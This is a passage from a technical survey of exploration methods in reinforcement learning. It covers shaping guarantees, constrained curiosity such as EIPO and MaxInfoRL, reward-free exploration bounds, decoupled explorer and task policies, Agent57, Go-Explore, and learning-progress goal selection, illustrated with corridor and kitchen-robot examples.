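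Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that a designer who knows nothing about the environment or the task reward cannot safely use any other bonus based on single transitions, because every such bonus changes the optimal policy in some environment. Wiewiora later proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that a learner whose initial Q estimates include the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. This kind of shaping therefore amounts to a hint, given before training, about which states are good. The designer has to know enough to give that hint, but people mostly use curiosity when nobody knows which states lead to the goal.

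### Bonuses that depend on history

A curiosity bonus doesn't fit the original theorem. In the corridor, the count-based bonus is 0.05 for the first step beside the source and 0.016 for the tenth, even though the agent is in the same place both times. No potential that depends only on the agent's location can produce both numbers. RND and information gain don't fit either, because they depend on everything the agent has seen in training.

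One solution is to define the potential over the agent's entire history h, as *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) does, so that it can reflect the value of information as well as of places. Suppose the potential is 0.05 times the number of different cells the agent has visited. After ten cells, entering an eleventh adds 0.99 × 0.55 − 0.5, or 0.0445, to the reward. A step that finds nothing new subtracts 0.005, so the agent no longer gains by lingering.

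Episodes that end after a fixed time cause another problem, because the term γᴺΦ(s_N) no longer vanishes. If the place beside the source has a potential of 5 and the episode stops after 50 steps, an agent that waits there keeps 0.99⁵⁰ × 5, or about 3, which is more than the exit is worth. In 2017 Grześ fixed this for ordinary potentials by setting the final state's potential to zero.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) introduced a way to convert existing curiosity bonuses into a potential-based form, and Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) generalised it in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. Their method, PBIM, gives the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts the total, increased to make up for discounting. An agent that spends 99 steps beside the source collects 4.95 in bonuses and loses 8.52 on the hundredth step.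 Discounted to the start of the episode, both amounts equal 3.15, so the agent gains nothing by waiting. The proof requires that no bonus depend on the agent's later actions. Novelty and surprise bonuses meet this condition, but most empowerment rewards do not.

An exploration bonus still motivates the agent, even though a later penalty always cancels it, because the agent learns about the bonus long before it learns about the penalty. Forbes and colleagues deliberately put the penalty at the end of the episode so that the agent would be slow to connect the two. An agent with perfect foresight would ignore the bonus completely.

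They also introduced a broader family of methods, generalised reward matching (GRM), which can cancel each bonus earlier, for example ten steps after the agent receives it. They tested both methods in a small grid world where the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A count-based bonus made agents dawdle. At its largest weight, 0.025, the trained agent took 62 steps per episode on average and needed about 6 million training steps to reach that level. When each bonus was cancelled after ten steps, the agent took 38 steps per episode and needed only 1.2 million training steps. Without any bonus, it almost never reached the goal. With PBIM, it took 51 steps per episode if the average bonus was first subtracted from each bonus. Without that adjustment, it did as badly as with no bonus.

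Subtracting the bonuses later worked poorly in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The amount to be subtracted compounds at every step, so in the corridor an agent that stays for 1,000 steps collects about 50 in bonuses and then loses about 115,000. In the 2025 experiments, PBIM agents never scored a point, and Forbes and colleagues attributed the failure to this compounding. GRM worked best when it subtracted each bonus after one step, but it still scored significantly less than ordinary RND, which has no guarantee.

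Their replacement, ADOPS, doesn't require repayment. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonuses. If an action is worse for the task than the agent's current policy, ADOPS cuts the bonus, if necessary, just enough to keep the action worse overall. If an action is at least as good for the task, it raises the bonus, if necessary, to keep the action at least as good overall. For example, suppose an agent has learned to walk down a corridor to the exit, and waiting one step first would lower its task value from 0.904 to 0.895. With λ = 1, ADOPS cuts the bonus for waiting from 0.05 to just under the difference of 0.009. With λ = 0.1, the weighted bonus is only 0.005, so ADOPS leaves it alone.

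The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy that changing one action would clearly improve. Early estimates are poor, so the most successful version, ADOPES, phases in the corrections during training. Over 20 runs of *Montezuma's Revenge*, it scored significantly higher than RND alone. This is a good result for a method with a guarantee, but it covers only one game and one type of bonus.

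### Curiosity under a constraint

Policy invariance can also serve as a constraint that the agent tries to satisfy while it learns. Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), the method of Chen and colleagues, starts from this problem:

maximise J_E+I(π) subject to J_E(π) = maximum over π′ of J_E(π′)

Here J_E is the average return from the task reward, and J_E+I is the average return from both rewards together. The agent can pursue curiosity to any extent that doesn't lower its task return below the highest possible value. Because that value isn't known in advance, EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses that policy's return as a substitute.

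A Lagrange multiplier α, a standard device for turning a constraint into a price, sets the cost of falling short. The mixed policy learns from

(1 + α) r_E + r_I

so the effective weight on curiosity is 1/(1 + α). Training then repeats three steps:

1. The mixed policy acts, and the task-only policy learns from the data until progress stalls.
2. The task-only policy acts, and the mixed policy learns from the data until progress stalls.
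3. EIPO compares their task returns. If the mixed policy earns less, α rises and suppresses curiosity. If it earns more, α falls and curiosity gets more weight.

In the corridor, the mixed policy leaves the source once (1 + α) × 0.904 exceeds 5, which requires an α of about 4.53. Suppose α starts at zero and each update adds half the difference in task return between the task-only and mixed policies. While the first reaches the exit and the second stays beside the source, α grows by 0.452 per update, so the agent leaves after 11 updates. If neither policy has found the exit, the difference is zero and α doesn't change, so curiosity keeps its weight while the agent still needs to explore.

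In a small navigation test, the task reward was at the top of the map, and randomly placed dots at the bottom supplied endless novelty. α showed roughly this pattern, falling for about the first half-million steps, levelling off as the agent found the task reward, and rising after about a million steps. RND alone did worse than an agent without a bonus, while EIPO did better than both.

Chen's team then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. RND with a single λ for all games had a 49% chance of beating the task-only agent, while EIPO had a 65% chance. EIPO also had a 59% chance of beating an agent whose bonus decayed on a fixed schedule, possibly in part because games need different schedules. In most games α rose during training, but in *Carnival* it fell late in training, and the score jumped at the same time.

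On the hard games, defined as those where RND had beaten the task-only agent, EIPO's average was slightly higher than that of the best RND variant, but the uncertainty was far too large to tell them apart. EIPO's main benefit is therefore that it avoids the harm a bonus does on easy games while keeping its help on hard ones. An earlier method that also trained two similar policies, but without the constraint, did very badly on the hard games. EIPO improved results less consistently when it used Pathak's 2017 prediction-error bonus instead of RND. Pathak, who was not involved in the work, told MIT News in *Ensuring AI works with the right dose of curiosity* that it would be interesting to see how such methods do on real robots.

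EIPO's constraint is exact in theory, but the algorithm only approximates it. The approximation can fail because the task-only policy is the best the agent has found so far, which may be far from the best possible. In *MaxInfoRL*, Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024) added a penalty for large movements to several simulated control tasks, which made doing nothing an easy but poor solution. EIPO's weight on curiosity quickly fell to zero, and the agent explored too little. A plausible explanation is that any exploring policy incurred the penalty and so looked worse than a task-only policy that stayed still.

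MaxInfoRL puts the constraint on exploration instead. Its bonus is an upper bound on the information gained from an action, which it calculates by adding up

log(1 + σₙ² / σ²)

over everything the agent predicts. Here σₙ² measures how much an ensemble of models disagrees, and σ² is the variance of the noise. When disagreement is three times the noise, each term is 1.39, and when it is a hundredth of the noise, 0.01. MaxInfoRL requires the current policy to seek at least as much information as a slowly updated copy of itself. It raises the weight on the bonus when the policy falls short and lowers it otherwise.

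On the tasks with movement costs, MaxInfoRL did better than EIPO, than a fixed sum of rewards, and than the same learning algorithm without a bonus. It also matched or beat the alternatives on standard control tasks, including ones where a simulated humanoid had to learn to stand, walk and run from camera images. But training its ensemble takes extra computation, and Sukhija and colleagues prove only that the algorithm converges to the best policy for the combined objective, which need not be best for the task. The constraint would not stop the corridor agent from staying beside a source of novelty that remained learnable for a very long time.

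### When a limited agent needs a different reward

All of these methods treat a change in the optimal policy as damage. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg, whose 2010 experiments produced the box-opening agents, dispute that premise. They separate the designer's measure of success, M, from the reward R that the agent learns from, and define the best reward by its results:

best R = the R that maximises E[M(h)]

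where h is everything the agent does over its lifetime while it learns from R. An agent with unlimited time, memory and computing power could do no better than to receive M itself as its reward. A limited agent may do better, as measured by M, with a reward that differs from it.

Suppose the corridor agent can take a 10-step path along a ledge or a 14-step detour. It has a 5% chance of slipping off the ledge at each step, but it plans as if every move succeeds. It therefore values the ledge at 0.904 and the detour at 0.869, and chooses the ledge. It actually gets across only 60% of the time, so the ledge's true value is 0.541. A penalty of 0.02 for each step on the ledge lowers the agent's estimate to 0.713, so it takes the detour. The penalty helps because it changes which policy the agent considers best. If the agent plans all the way to the exit, a potential-based reward would leave its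 mistaken ranking unchanged.

The *Montezuma's Revenge* results support the same conclusion. By the second half of training, the PIES agent was learning only from the game score, which was what the designers wanted to maximise. It still finished with a lower score than the agents that kept a curiosity bonus, although the difference from plain RND narrowly missed statistical significance. The bonus apparently still helped an agent that was far from mastering the game.

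The difficulty is finding the right R. Singh and colleagues searched through many candidates, which is practical only in small worlds. In 2018 Zheng, Oh and Singh showed how an agent could learn its intrinsic reward by gradient ascent, a method of small improving steps. The agent first updates its policy using the task reward plus the current intrinsic reward. It then measures how the updated policy does on the task alone, and works backward through the update to find out how a small change in the intrinsic reward would have changed that result. Finally, it adjusts the intrinsic reward in the direction that would have earned more task reward. If θ′ stands for the updated policy's parameters and η for those of the intrinsic reward, the calculation is

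∂J_E/∂η = ∂J_E/∂θ′ × ∂θ′/∂η

Across Atari games and simulated robots, agents with the learned reward did better in most cases than agents with task reward alone. In the corridor, the method would reduce a bonus that kept the agent from the exit, but only after the agent had reached the exit at least occasionally. Until then, the task return is zero whatever the bonus is. Learned rewards therefore can't replace curiosity where task reward is hardest to find.

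This argument weakens the case for policy invariance as a goal, but a designer who gives up invariance loses a safeguard. The designer then has to rely on tests to show that the new reward serves the task, and those tests cover only the environments the designer tried.

### The limits of a guarantee

Even an exact guarantee covers only optimal policies, which agents in complex environments rarely reach. PBIM preserved the optimal policy for *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the agents trained with it scored nothing.

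Policy invariance also doesn't restrict what the agent does while it learns. If a kitchen robot got a bonus for shattering a glass, PBIM would cancel the bonus at the end of the episode, but the glass would still be broken. This hardly matters in a simulator, but when a robot learns in someone's home, the owner has to live with whatever it does while exploring.

The guarantee also preserves the task reward as the designer wrote it, including any loophole like the one that taught the bicycle agent to ride in circles. Forbes and colleagues state in their 2024 paper that they are concerned mainly with situations in which the task reward is precisely known and available to the agent. The kitchen robot's task reward has no term for glasses, so washing the dishes earns the same whether or not the robot then drops one. Potential-based shaping leaves the two policies tied. EIPO's constraint is worse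 in this case because both policies satisfy it, so the agent can choose whichever brings more intrinsic reward and will drop the glass if breaking it is surprising.

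## Does it help to keep exploring and doing the task apart?

A designer can avoid the difficulties of a combined reward by keeping the rewards separate. If the policy that does the task learns only from r_E, no bonus can teach it to prefer a source of novelty to the exit. Exploration then affects that policy only through the experience it supplies. The designer still has to decide how much time the agent spends exploring, and the agent has to learn its task from experience gathered for another purpose.

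### Exploring before there is a task

The simplest separation is in time, as in the two-phase benchmark. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much exploration this takes in a world with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The agent explores without seeing any reward. Someone then gives it a reward function, which can pay anything from 0 to 1 at each step. Without acting in the world again, the agent must compute a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. The algorithm that Jin's team designed does this with high probability after a number of episodes that grows roughly as

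H⁵S²A / ε²

leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. Halving the permitted error therefore quadruples the exploration.

The agent first sets itself a temporary goal for every state and time step, with a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. An ordinary learning algorithm finds policies for each goal. The agent then repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, follows it and records what happens. From these records it estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and it can then plan for any reward function. It can ignore states that are nearly impossible to reach, because they add almost nothing to any policy's return. With 100 states, ten-step episodes and ε = 0.1, it can ignore a state if even the best policy for reaching it has less than a 1 in 200,000 chance of success.

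Not knowing the task in advance multiplies the number of episodes needed by about S. When the agent knows the reward function, about SAH²/ε² episodes are enough. Jin and colleagues proved that without a reward function, no method can guarantee success in every such world with fewer than about S²AH²/ε². For a maze with 121 cells, that is 121 times as many episodes. Adding the useless vertical axis from the earlier maze experiment multiplies the number of cells by 11, so a known task needs 11 times as many episodes and reward-free exploration needs 121 times as many, even ignoring the extra actions.

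But the agent explores only once, and its data can then be used for any number of tasks. Going by these two bounds, exploring without a task saves effort once the agent will face more than about S tasks. For a single task known from the start, it takes more effort than exploring with that task in mind. Designers who keep rewriting a reward function until the agent behaves as they want are in a similar position to those with many tasks, since each rewrite is in effect a new task.

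*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) improved on the bound with a simpler algorithm, which directly reduces the agent's error in estimating the value of every policy under every reward. Neither result helps much with camera images, where S is very large. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) replaces the number of states with a number of features, d, and needs about H⁵d²/ε² episodes when the transition probabilities are a weighted mixture of known components. But the paper also cites a proof that the number of episodes can grow exponentially with H when only the optimal values have a simple linear form. Reward-free exploration in a large world therefore depends on regularities in how the world works, and a designer may not know whether they hold.

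### Two practical tests

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, built Plan2Explore, an agent that learns from images and explores before it is given a task. It learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, and an ensemble of five smaller predictors. It then trains an exploration policy inside the model to seek situations where the five predictors disagree. Because it plans ahead, it can look for situations it expects to be new, whereas many earlier agents measured novelty only after reaching them. When someone supplies a task, the agent labels its stored experience with the new reward and trains a new policy inside the model.

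Without any practice on the task, the agent performed nearly as well across 20 simulated control tasks as Dreamer, a similar agent that received the task reward throughout, and outperformed it at making a one-legged robot hop. In a second test, the agent explored for only 1,000 episodes, then trained with the task reward for 100 to 150 episodes. It eventually matched or outperformed Dreamer on every task tested. These results come from three runs per experiment.

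A smaller experiment better shows why exploring without a task can be useful. Sekar's team trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then used its data to train policies for running backward and flipping in either direction. The data was excellent for running forward, but on the three new tasks the policies did about as badly as those of an agent that had collected its data at random. Plan2Explore, which explored without a task, did well on all three.

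In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) compared eight exploration methods more strictly, on twelve tasks using a simulated walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. All eight methods used the same underlying learning algorithm, so differences between them came from the intrinsic reward. Each agent trained for 2 million steps without task reward and then for 100,000 steps with it. The team compared the resulting scores with those of agents that had trained on the task for 2 million steps, and found that none of the eight methods solved the benchmark.

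A year later, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported nearly optimal performance from images. It also found that value estimates trained on intrinsic reward did not transfer easily to new tasks, which is unsurprising because an estimate of how much novelty lies ahead is little help in making a robot stand up. Plan2Explore avoids this problem by keeping its data and world model but learning new values for each task. Its approach of planning toward ensemble disagreement is still in use, for example in the 2026 method of Joseph and colleagues.

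### One policy explores while another learns the task

If an agent already has a task and can't wait for a separate exploration phase, it can train two policies at once. One explores and gathers data, and the other learns the task from that data. The task policy must therefore learn off-policy, meaning from actions that a different policy chose.

Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, trained one policy to explore, using the task reward plus λ times an intrinsic reward, and another to do the task, using the task reward alone. They tested values of λ from 0.01 to 100 on a small grid with the task reward in the far corner, where exploring and doing the task call for similar behaviour. Two of their three decoupled agents came close to the best possible return at almost every value. Agents with a single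 policy were more sensitive to λ, particularly when it was large.

In the other test, Hallway, exploration can conflict with the task. The agent starts at the left end of a corridor and earns 1 for reaching a goal cell, then 1 more each time it stays there for ten steps. There may be more empty cells beyond the goal, and a curious agent has an incentive to explore them. Every agent failed when λ was very large or very small, although the decoupled ones were slightly more robust. On some of the harder tasks, decoupled agents reached high returns after up to 40% fewer episodes than the best single-policy agents.

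The gains were uneven, however. With the goal 30 cells away and nothing beyond it, a decoupled agent with a count-based bonus had an average return of 0.55 over training, compared with −0.33 for a single policy with the same bonus. With Pathak's prediction-error bonus, the single policy did better, averaging 1.16 to the decoupled agent's 0.52. A decoupled agent based on Q-learning did well on the grid but failed in the corridor, where its average return was negative in nearly every version of the task.

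These failures probably reflect the main drawback of separation: the task policy learns from data it would not have produced itself. An explorer that stays where it is with probability 0.5 at each step will stay for ten steps about once in 1,000 tries, but if that probability is 0.1, it will do so only about once in 10 billion. The task policy can't learn the value of something that never appears in its data. Most of the single-policy agents and some decoupled ones learned to reach the goal but then stepped back and forth between it and the next cell.

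A mismatch between the policies also makes learning unstable. A common correction multiplies each sample by

ρ = (probability that the task policy takes the action) / (probability that the exploring policy takes it)

If the task policy would take an action with probability 0.9 and the explorer takes it with probability 0.01, that sample gets a weight of 90. A few rare samples can then dominate an update. Schäfer and colleagues found that large swings in these weights appeared to coincide with some of the drops in the task policy's return. The problem grew when they trained the explorer on r_I alone. On the small grid, the task policy still learned to reach the corner even though the explorer never earned high returns, but in the corridor the task policy's performance suffered. Penalising the two policies for drifting apart made the results steadier, but it also gives up some of the separation,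 because the explorer has less freedom when it must stay close to the task policy.

*Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also trains both policies from the same stored experience, but the exploring policy learns only from the bonus. It doesn't have to converge, so it can change quickly as the bonus shrinks. The task policy can be used before exploration ends. *Offline Retraining for Online RL* (2023) postpones the separation. The agent explores optimistically with a bonus, then trains a new task policy on all the stored data, so the bonus doesn't bias the policy people use. That training can also give more weight to rare successes, which helps when the agent found the reward only a few times.

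### Separate values, combined when the agent acts

A single agent can also keep two sets of value estimates, Q for the task reward and U for the exploration reward, and combine them only when it chooses an action. Morere and Ramos use the rule

action = the a that maximises Q(s, a) + κ U(s, a)

where κ is the priority weight. In the earlier example of the side room whose bonuses had run out, the room now has Q = 0 and U = 0.5, and the path to the task has Q = 0.3 and U = 0. With κ = 1 the agent enters the side room, and as soon as someone sets κ to 0 it takes the path, without the five extra visits.

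Morere and Ramos tested this on a small taxi-driving task, stopping exploration once the agent had passed five test episodes in a row. Agents with separate values took an average of 111 episodes to reach that target, and their return afterwards averaged 0.08. Agents with a combined reward took 242 episodes and then averaged −33.26, because their estimates still contained the exploration bonuses. Multiplying the task reward by 100 and adjusting the exploration weight to match made no difference to the agents with separate values but made the others perform worse.

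However, Q estimates the task reward the agent will get if it keeps following the combined rule, exploration included. Setting κ to 0 changes the agent's behaviour at once, but the agent may need more learning before its estimates fit the new behaviour. This did little harm in the taxi test. In a task where exploring after a good move usually ruins it, the agent might treat the move as worthless until it relearned the move's value.

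### Choosing how curious to be in each episode

Separate policies still have to share one body or game controller, so something must choose which policy acts. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) trained 32 policies in a single network that takes the curiosity weight β, ranging from 0 to 0.3, as an input. All 32 policies collected the same amount of experience, and the agent's official score came from the one with β = 0.

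The novelty bonus in this agent never fades completely, because part of it resets every episode. A single policy trained on the combined reward would therefore do badly at the task, as it did on the Atari game *Pong*, where it scored −9.4. The version with 32 policies scored 19.6 out of a possible 21. The full agent beat a human benchmark on 51 of 57 Atari games. But it scored 533 on *Breakout*, compared with 838 for R2D2, the agent it was based on, which had no novelty bonus. On *Beam Rider*, it scored little more than a third of what R2D2 did. The task policy shared a network with 31 policies that were also rewarded for novelty, and training them seems to have interfered with it.

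Performance on the hard games fell slightly when half of each policy's training data came from the other policies. The curious policies apparently helped more through the shared network than through the experience they gathered, which is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for decoupling.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes a successor to the earlier agent. One of its two main changes was to estimate the values of task reward and intrinsic reward in separate networks and combine them as Q_E + β Q_I, where β sets the weight on intrinsic reward. The team tested this change in an empty room where touching a coin earned 1 and ended the episode. To maximize task reward, an agent should walk straight to the coin, but to explore, it should avoid the coin and visit every other cell. As the team raised the largest β, the older design's task policy increasingly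 failed to get the coin, while the task policy with separate networks stayed reliable over a much wider range.

The other change was to choose policies by their results. At the start of each episode, Agent57 treats its 32 policies as the arms of a bandit, the standard name for a problem in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. It scores each policy over a window of recent episodes:

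score = average task return + 1/√N

where N is the number of times it chose that policy within the window. Half the time it picks the policy with the highest score, and half the time it picks one at random.

Here is one round with three policies instead of 32, in a task where the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent has played 45 episodes, all still within the window.

| Curiosity weight β | Episodes | Successes | Average return | 1/√N | Score |
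|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 7 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The most curious policy has the highest score, mainly because the agent has hardly tried it. Including random picks, the probability that the agent chooses it next is 0.5 + 0.5/3, or about 67%. If the agent chooses it and fails, the policy's record becomes one success in five, its score drops to 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65, and the policy with β = 0.1 then has the highest score. If the agent succeeds, the most curious policy's score rises to 0.85 and remains the highest.

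The score leaves out intrinsic reward, so the agent doesn't choose a policy for more episodes just because it earns a lot of it. If no policy has found any task reward, all the averages are zero and the rule selects whichever policy the agent has tried least, so the agent keeps using curious policies. The window matters because the policies change as they learn, which makes old results a poor guide to what a policy can do now. The 1/√N term is never more than 1, however, so in a game with scores in the thousands it has almost no effect, and the agent tries neglected policies almost entirely through random picks.

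Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. It passed 51 of them within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for *Skiing*, about 41 years of continuous play. On *James Bond*, *Gravitar* and several other games, it favoured curious policies early in training and less curious ones later, which fits Chen and colleagues' observation that the best weight on exploration can change during training. But the more curious policies generally also had lower discount factors, so the shift may partly reflect a growing need to plan further ahead.

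The bandit helped even without curiosity. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave R2D2 a bandit that chose only among discount factors, and it beat the benchmark on 54 games, with a higher median score than Agent57. Curiosity was decisive on a few very hard games but seems to have lowered scores on many others. In 2022 Kapturowski and colleagues presented MEME, a descendant of Agent57 that beat the same benchmark on all 57 games with 390 million frames, 200 times fewer than Agent57 needed.

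### Switching within an episode

Some tasks require an agent to switch between exploring and doing the task within an episode. A robot, for example, may need to explore only after it has picked something up. Scheduled Auxiliary Control, which Riedmiller and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides each episode into stretches and uses a scheduler to choose which policy acts in each. One policy pursues the assigned task, such as stacking blocks, and the others pursue simple auxiliary rewards, such as touching or moving a block. Every policy learns from the data collected by all of them. If the arm lifts a block in one stretch and tries to stack it in the next, it starts the second stretch from a position where stacking can succeed.

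The scheduler can choose at random or learn which sequences lead to the most reward on the assigned task. Agents trained with this method learned to stack blocks in simulation from sparse rewards, while agents trained on the stacking reward alone did not. The method also worked on a real robot arm, which learned to lift a block. But the method's designers wrote the auxiliary rewards by hand, with a good idea of which skills would be useful, and curiosity-driven exploration doesn't have that guidance.

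In 2021 Pislar and colleagues asked when an agent should switch between exploring and exploiting within an episode. It can switch after a fixed number of steps, at random, or in response to a signal. One of their signals compares what the agent expected k steps ago with how things turned out:

| V(state k steps ago) − discounted reward since then − γᵏ V(state now) |

Ten steps from the exit, the corridor agent estimates its return at 0.904. Five steps later its estimate is 0.951, which discounts back to 0.904, so the signal is zero and the agent keeps walking. If it finds a locked door and its estimate falls to 0.2, the signal jumps to 0.71 and the agent starts exploring. A separate mechanism adjusts the threshold to keep the average rate of switching near a target, so the designer doesn't have to guess one for every task. Pislar's team reported promising results on seven Atari games when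 agents switched within episodes.

### Returning before exploring

In Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2019, the agent starts an episode by returning to a promising place and only then explores. They designed it to fix two failures of exploration bonuses. The first, which they call detachment, is that an agent loses track of places it hasn't finished exploring. Suppose it gets halfway down a left-hand corridor and then happens to spend some time in a right-hand one. It has already used up the bonuses at the near end of the left corridor, so nothing draws it back to the unexplored half.

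The other failure, derailment, happens when the agent does try to go back but keeps exploring on the way. If each action has a 5% chance of being replaced with a harmful random one, the agent has about a 0.6% chance of completing a path that needs 100 exact steps.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of places, treating similar screens as one place, and stores the best known way to reach each. It then repeats a simple cycle:

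1. Pick a place from the archive, favouring those it has visited less.
2. Return there without exploring.
3. Explore from there, for example with random actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive, and replace stored routes when it finds better ones.

In the original version, the agent returned by restoring a saved state of the game. The routes it found could fail if anything changed slightly, so a later phase trained a policy to imitate them under random disturbances. These policies averaged more than 43,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, over four times the scores of Never Give Up and Agent57. The comparison is not quite fair, since those two agents never restored saved states. A 2021 version used a goal-conditioned policy to return, so it didn't need saved states, but the agent had to learn how to get back.

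Never Give Up addresses detachment by resetting part of its bonus every episode. The near end of the left corridor then earns the agent a bonus again, which can lead it back to the unexplored half. This is less direct than using an archive, and the agent can still derail on the way.

Recent successors have kept the return-then-explore rule but changed how the agent chooses where to return. Intelligent Go-Explore (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses a language model instead of hand-written rules to identify promising archived states. In the same year, *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* applied the idea to mathematical reasoning, where a model returns to uncertain points in its own solutions and tries new continuations.

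### What happens while the agent explores

A task policy trained only on r_E gets no reward for breaking a glass for novelty, unlike a policy trained under EIPO's constraint. But the exploring policy acts in the same kitchen and can still break the glass. If it learns from r_I alone, it lacks even the restraint that training on the assigned task might provide.

The reward-free guarantee holds only if the agent visits every state it could reach with reasonable probability, and tries every action there, often enough to learn what happens. The robot can easily reach a state where the floor is covered in broken glass, so it must visit that state too. Ignoring such states would save the glasses, but the robot would then no longer be guaranteed a good policy for every reward function.

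Agent57's bandit doesn't solve this, because it scores policies by task return, which doesn't include the glasses. Go-Explore can undo a disastrous move by restoring a saved game, but a robot can't undo damage to a kitchen that way. Separate values at least let the owner turn exploration off immediately by setting κ to 0, and Morere and Ramos suggest reducing it in critical situations. While κ is above zero, only separate limits on the robot's actions can rule out a particular kind of damage.

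## How do agents choose which skill to practise next?

An agent can weigh its own drives against people's goals when it chooses which goal to pursue. Designers of autotelic agents, which set their own goals, usually want that choice to produce many skills quickly. Learning progress, the rate at which the agent is improving at a goal, suits this aim because it is close to zero both for goals the agent has mastered and for goals it can't reach. But it is a poor guide to what a user wants done.

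### The learning-progress rule

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019), in *CURIOUS*, trained a simulated robot arm that faced two cubes on a table. It had four types of goal: moving its gripper to a point, pushing a cube to a target, lifting a cube to a target, and stacking one cube on the other. A single network learned all four. In 10% of episodes the agent tested itself on a random goal, without exploratory noise, and recorded whether it succeeded. If Cᵢ is its success rate over the latest batch of tests on goal type i, then

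LPᵢ = Cᵢ (latest batch) − Cᵢ (batch before)

and the probability that the agent practises type i next is

pᵢ = ε/N + (1 − ε) |LPᵢ| / (|LP₁| + … + |LP_N|)

where N is the number of goal types and ε is the share of choices the agent makes at random. Having picked a type, it draws a particular target at random.

Suppose ε = 0.3 and the arm has three types of goal, one mastered, one improving and one impossible.

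| Goal type | Success before | Success now | Absolute change | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 95% | 95% | 0 | 10% |
| Push a cube | 30% | 50% | 0.20 | 80% |
| Push a cube out of reach | 0% | 0% | 0 | 10% |

Now suppose that reaching falls from 95% to 75% while the agent practises pushing. Its absolute change is also 0.20, so the agent now chooses reaching and pushing 45% of the time each. The formula uses absolute values because, with signed values, a skill the agent was losing would rank below one it could never learn. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, make the same case to psychologists, whose formulas often omit the absolute value.

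The random choices also matter, because the agent can't detect that an impossible goal has become possible, or that it has got worse at a mastered one, without trying those goals occasionally.

Lopes and Oudeyer showed in 2012 that following true learning progress is the best strategy when skills are independent and each one improves fastest at the start. Robot skills often meet neither condition. For example, stacking depends on lifting, and a skill with a sparse reward may show no improvement for thousands of attempts and then improve quickly. The agent also has to predict future progress from past progress, and its predictions are wrong during that initial period without improvement.

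### Distraction and forgetting

To test resistance to distraction, Colas and colleagues added cubes that moved at random beyond the arm's reach, without telling the agent that it couldn't push them. With four of these impossible goals added to the four learnable ones, an agent that chooses at random wastes half its practice, and with seven it wastes 64%. The learning-progress rule's advantage over random choice grew with the number of distractions.

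The rule also produced a sensible order of learning. In one run, the arm first learned to control its gripper and then to push, but made little progress on lifting or stacking before about 35,000 episodes. Around episode 80,000, its success at lifting suddenly dropped, apparently because training on other goals had overwritten part of what the network had learned. The drop raised the absolute change for lifting, so the agent returned to practising it.

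The team couldn't trigger this kind of forgetting on demand, so they used a substitute. After about 240,000 episodes, they permanently shifted where the arm perceived one of the cubes to be, which spoiled one of four skills. Agents that chose skills by learning progress took 43,000 episodes to regain 95% of their earlier performance, while agents that chose at random took 78,000. The team ran each kind of agent ten times, and both kinds used the same network.

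The measure lags behind the agent's skill because it averages over past tests. The agent therefore keeps practising goals for a while after mastering them, and is slow to take up goals that have just become learnable.

### When a person's task joins the queue

Colas and colleagues contrast their agents, which have no assigned task, with agents that must comply with an engineer's wishes. But a household robot would have an assigned task, and the simplest design would put that task in the same queue as the other skills the robot could practise.

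A hypothetical kitchen robot has ten goals, ε = 0.3 and time for 100 attempts a day. Its owner wants it to wash the dishes, which it already does with a steady 95% success rate. As long as it is improving at any other goal, it chooses the dishes 3% of the time, or three times a day, whether or not any are dirty. It would choose them equally rarely if it couldn't wash dishes at all yet. It spends much of its time on the dishes only while it is getting better or worse at them, so an owner who relied on this rule would see the robot wash them less often once it had learned to do it well.

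Learning progress measures what is worth practising, so it is correctly low for a chore the robot has mastered, even though the chore still needs doing. A chore that is still too hard does need practice, but it shows no progress until the robot first succeeds. If the robot succeeds by luck once in 1,000 attempts and tries three times a day, its first success will take 333 days on average.

One fix is to guarantee the assigned goal a minimum share of the robot's attempts. Suppose the robot spends 30% of its attempts on that goal and applies the usual rule to the rest. Dishwashing then gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.03, or about 32% of attempts, which is about 32 a day, and the average wait for a first lucky success falls to 31 days. This works well for a skill the robot is still learning but badly for one it has mastered, because the share controls how often the robot washes dishes, not when. If dirty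 dishes arrive now, the robot will on average do two other things first.

An agent can also reserve fixed times for the goals people assign it. A robot might wash dishes from seven to eight every evening and practise what it likes during the rest of the day. Its owner can then predict when it will do chores, but a spill at noon won't be cleaned up until seven, and the robot reserves the full hour even when there are only two plates to wash.

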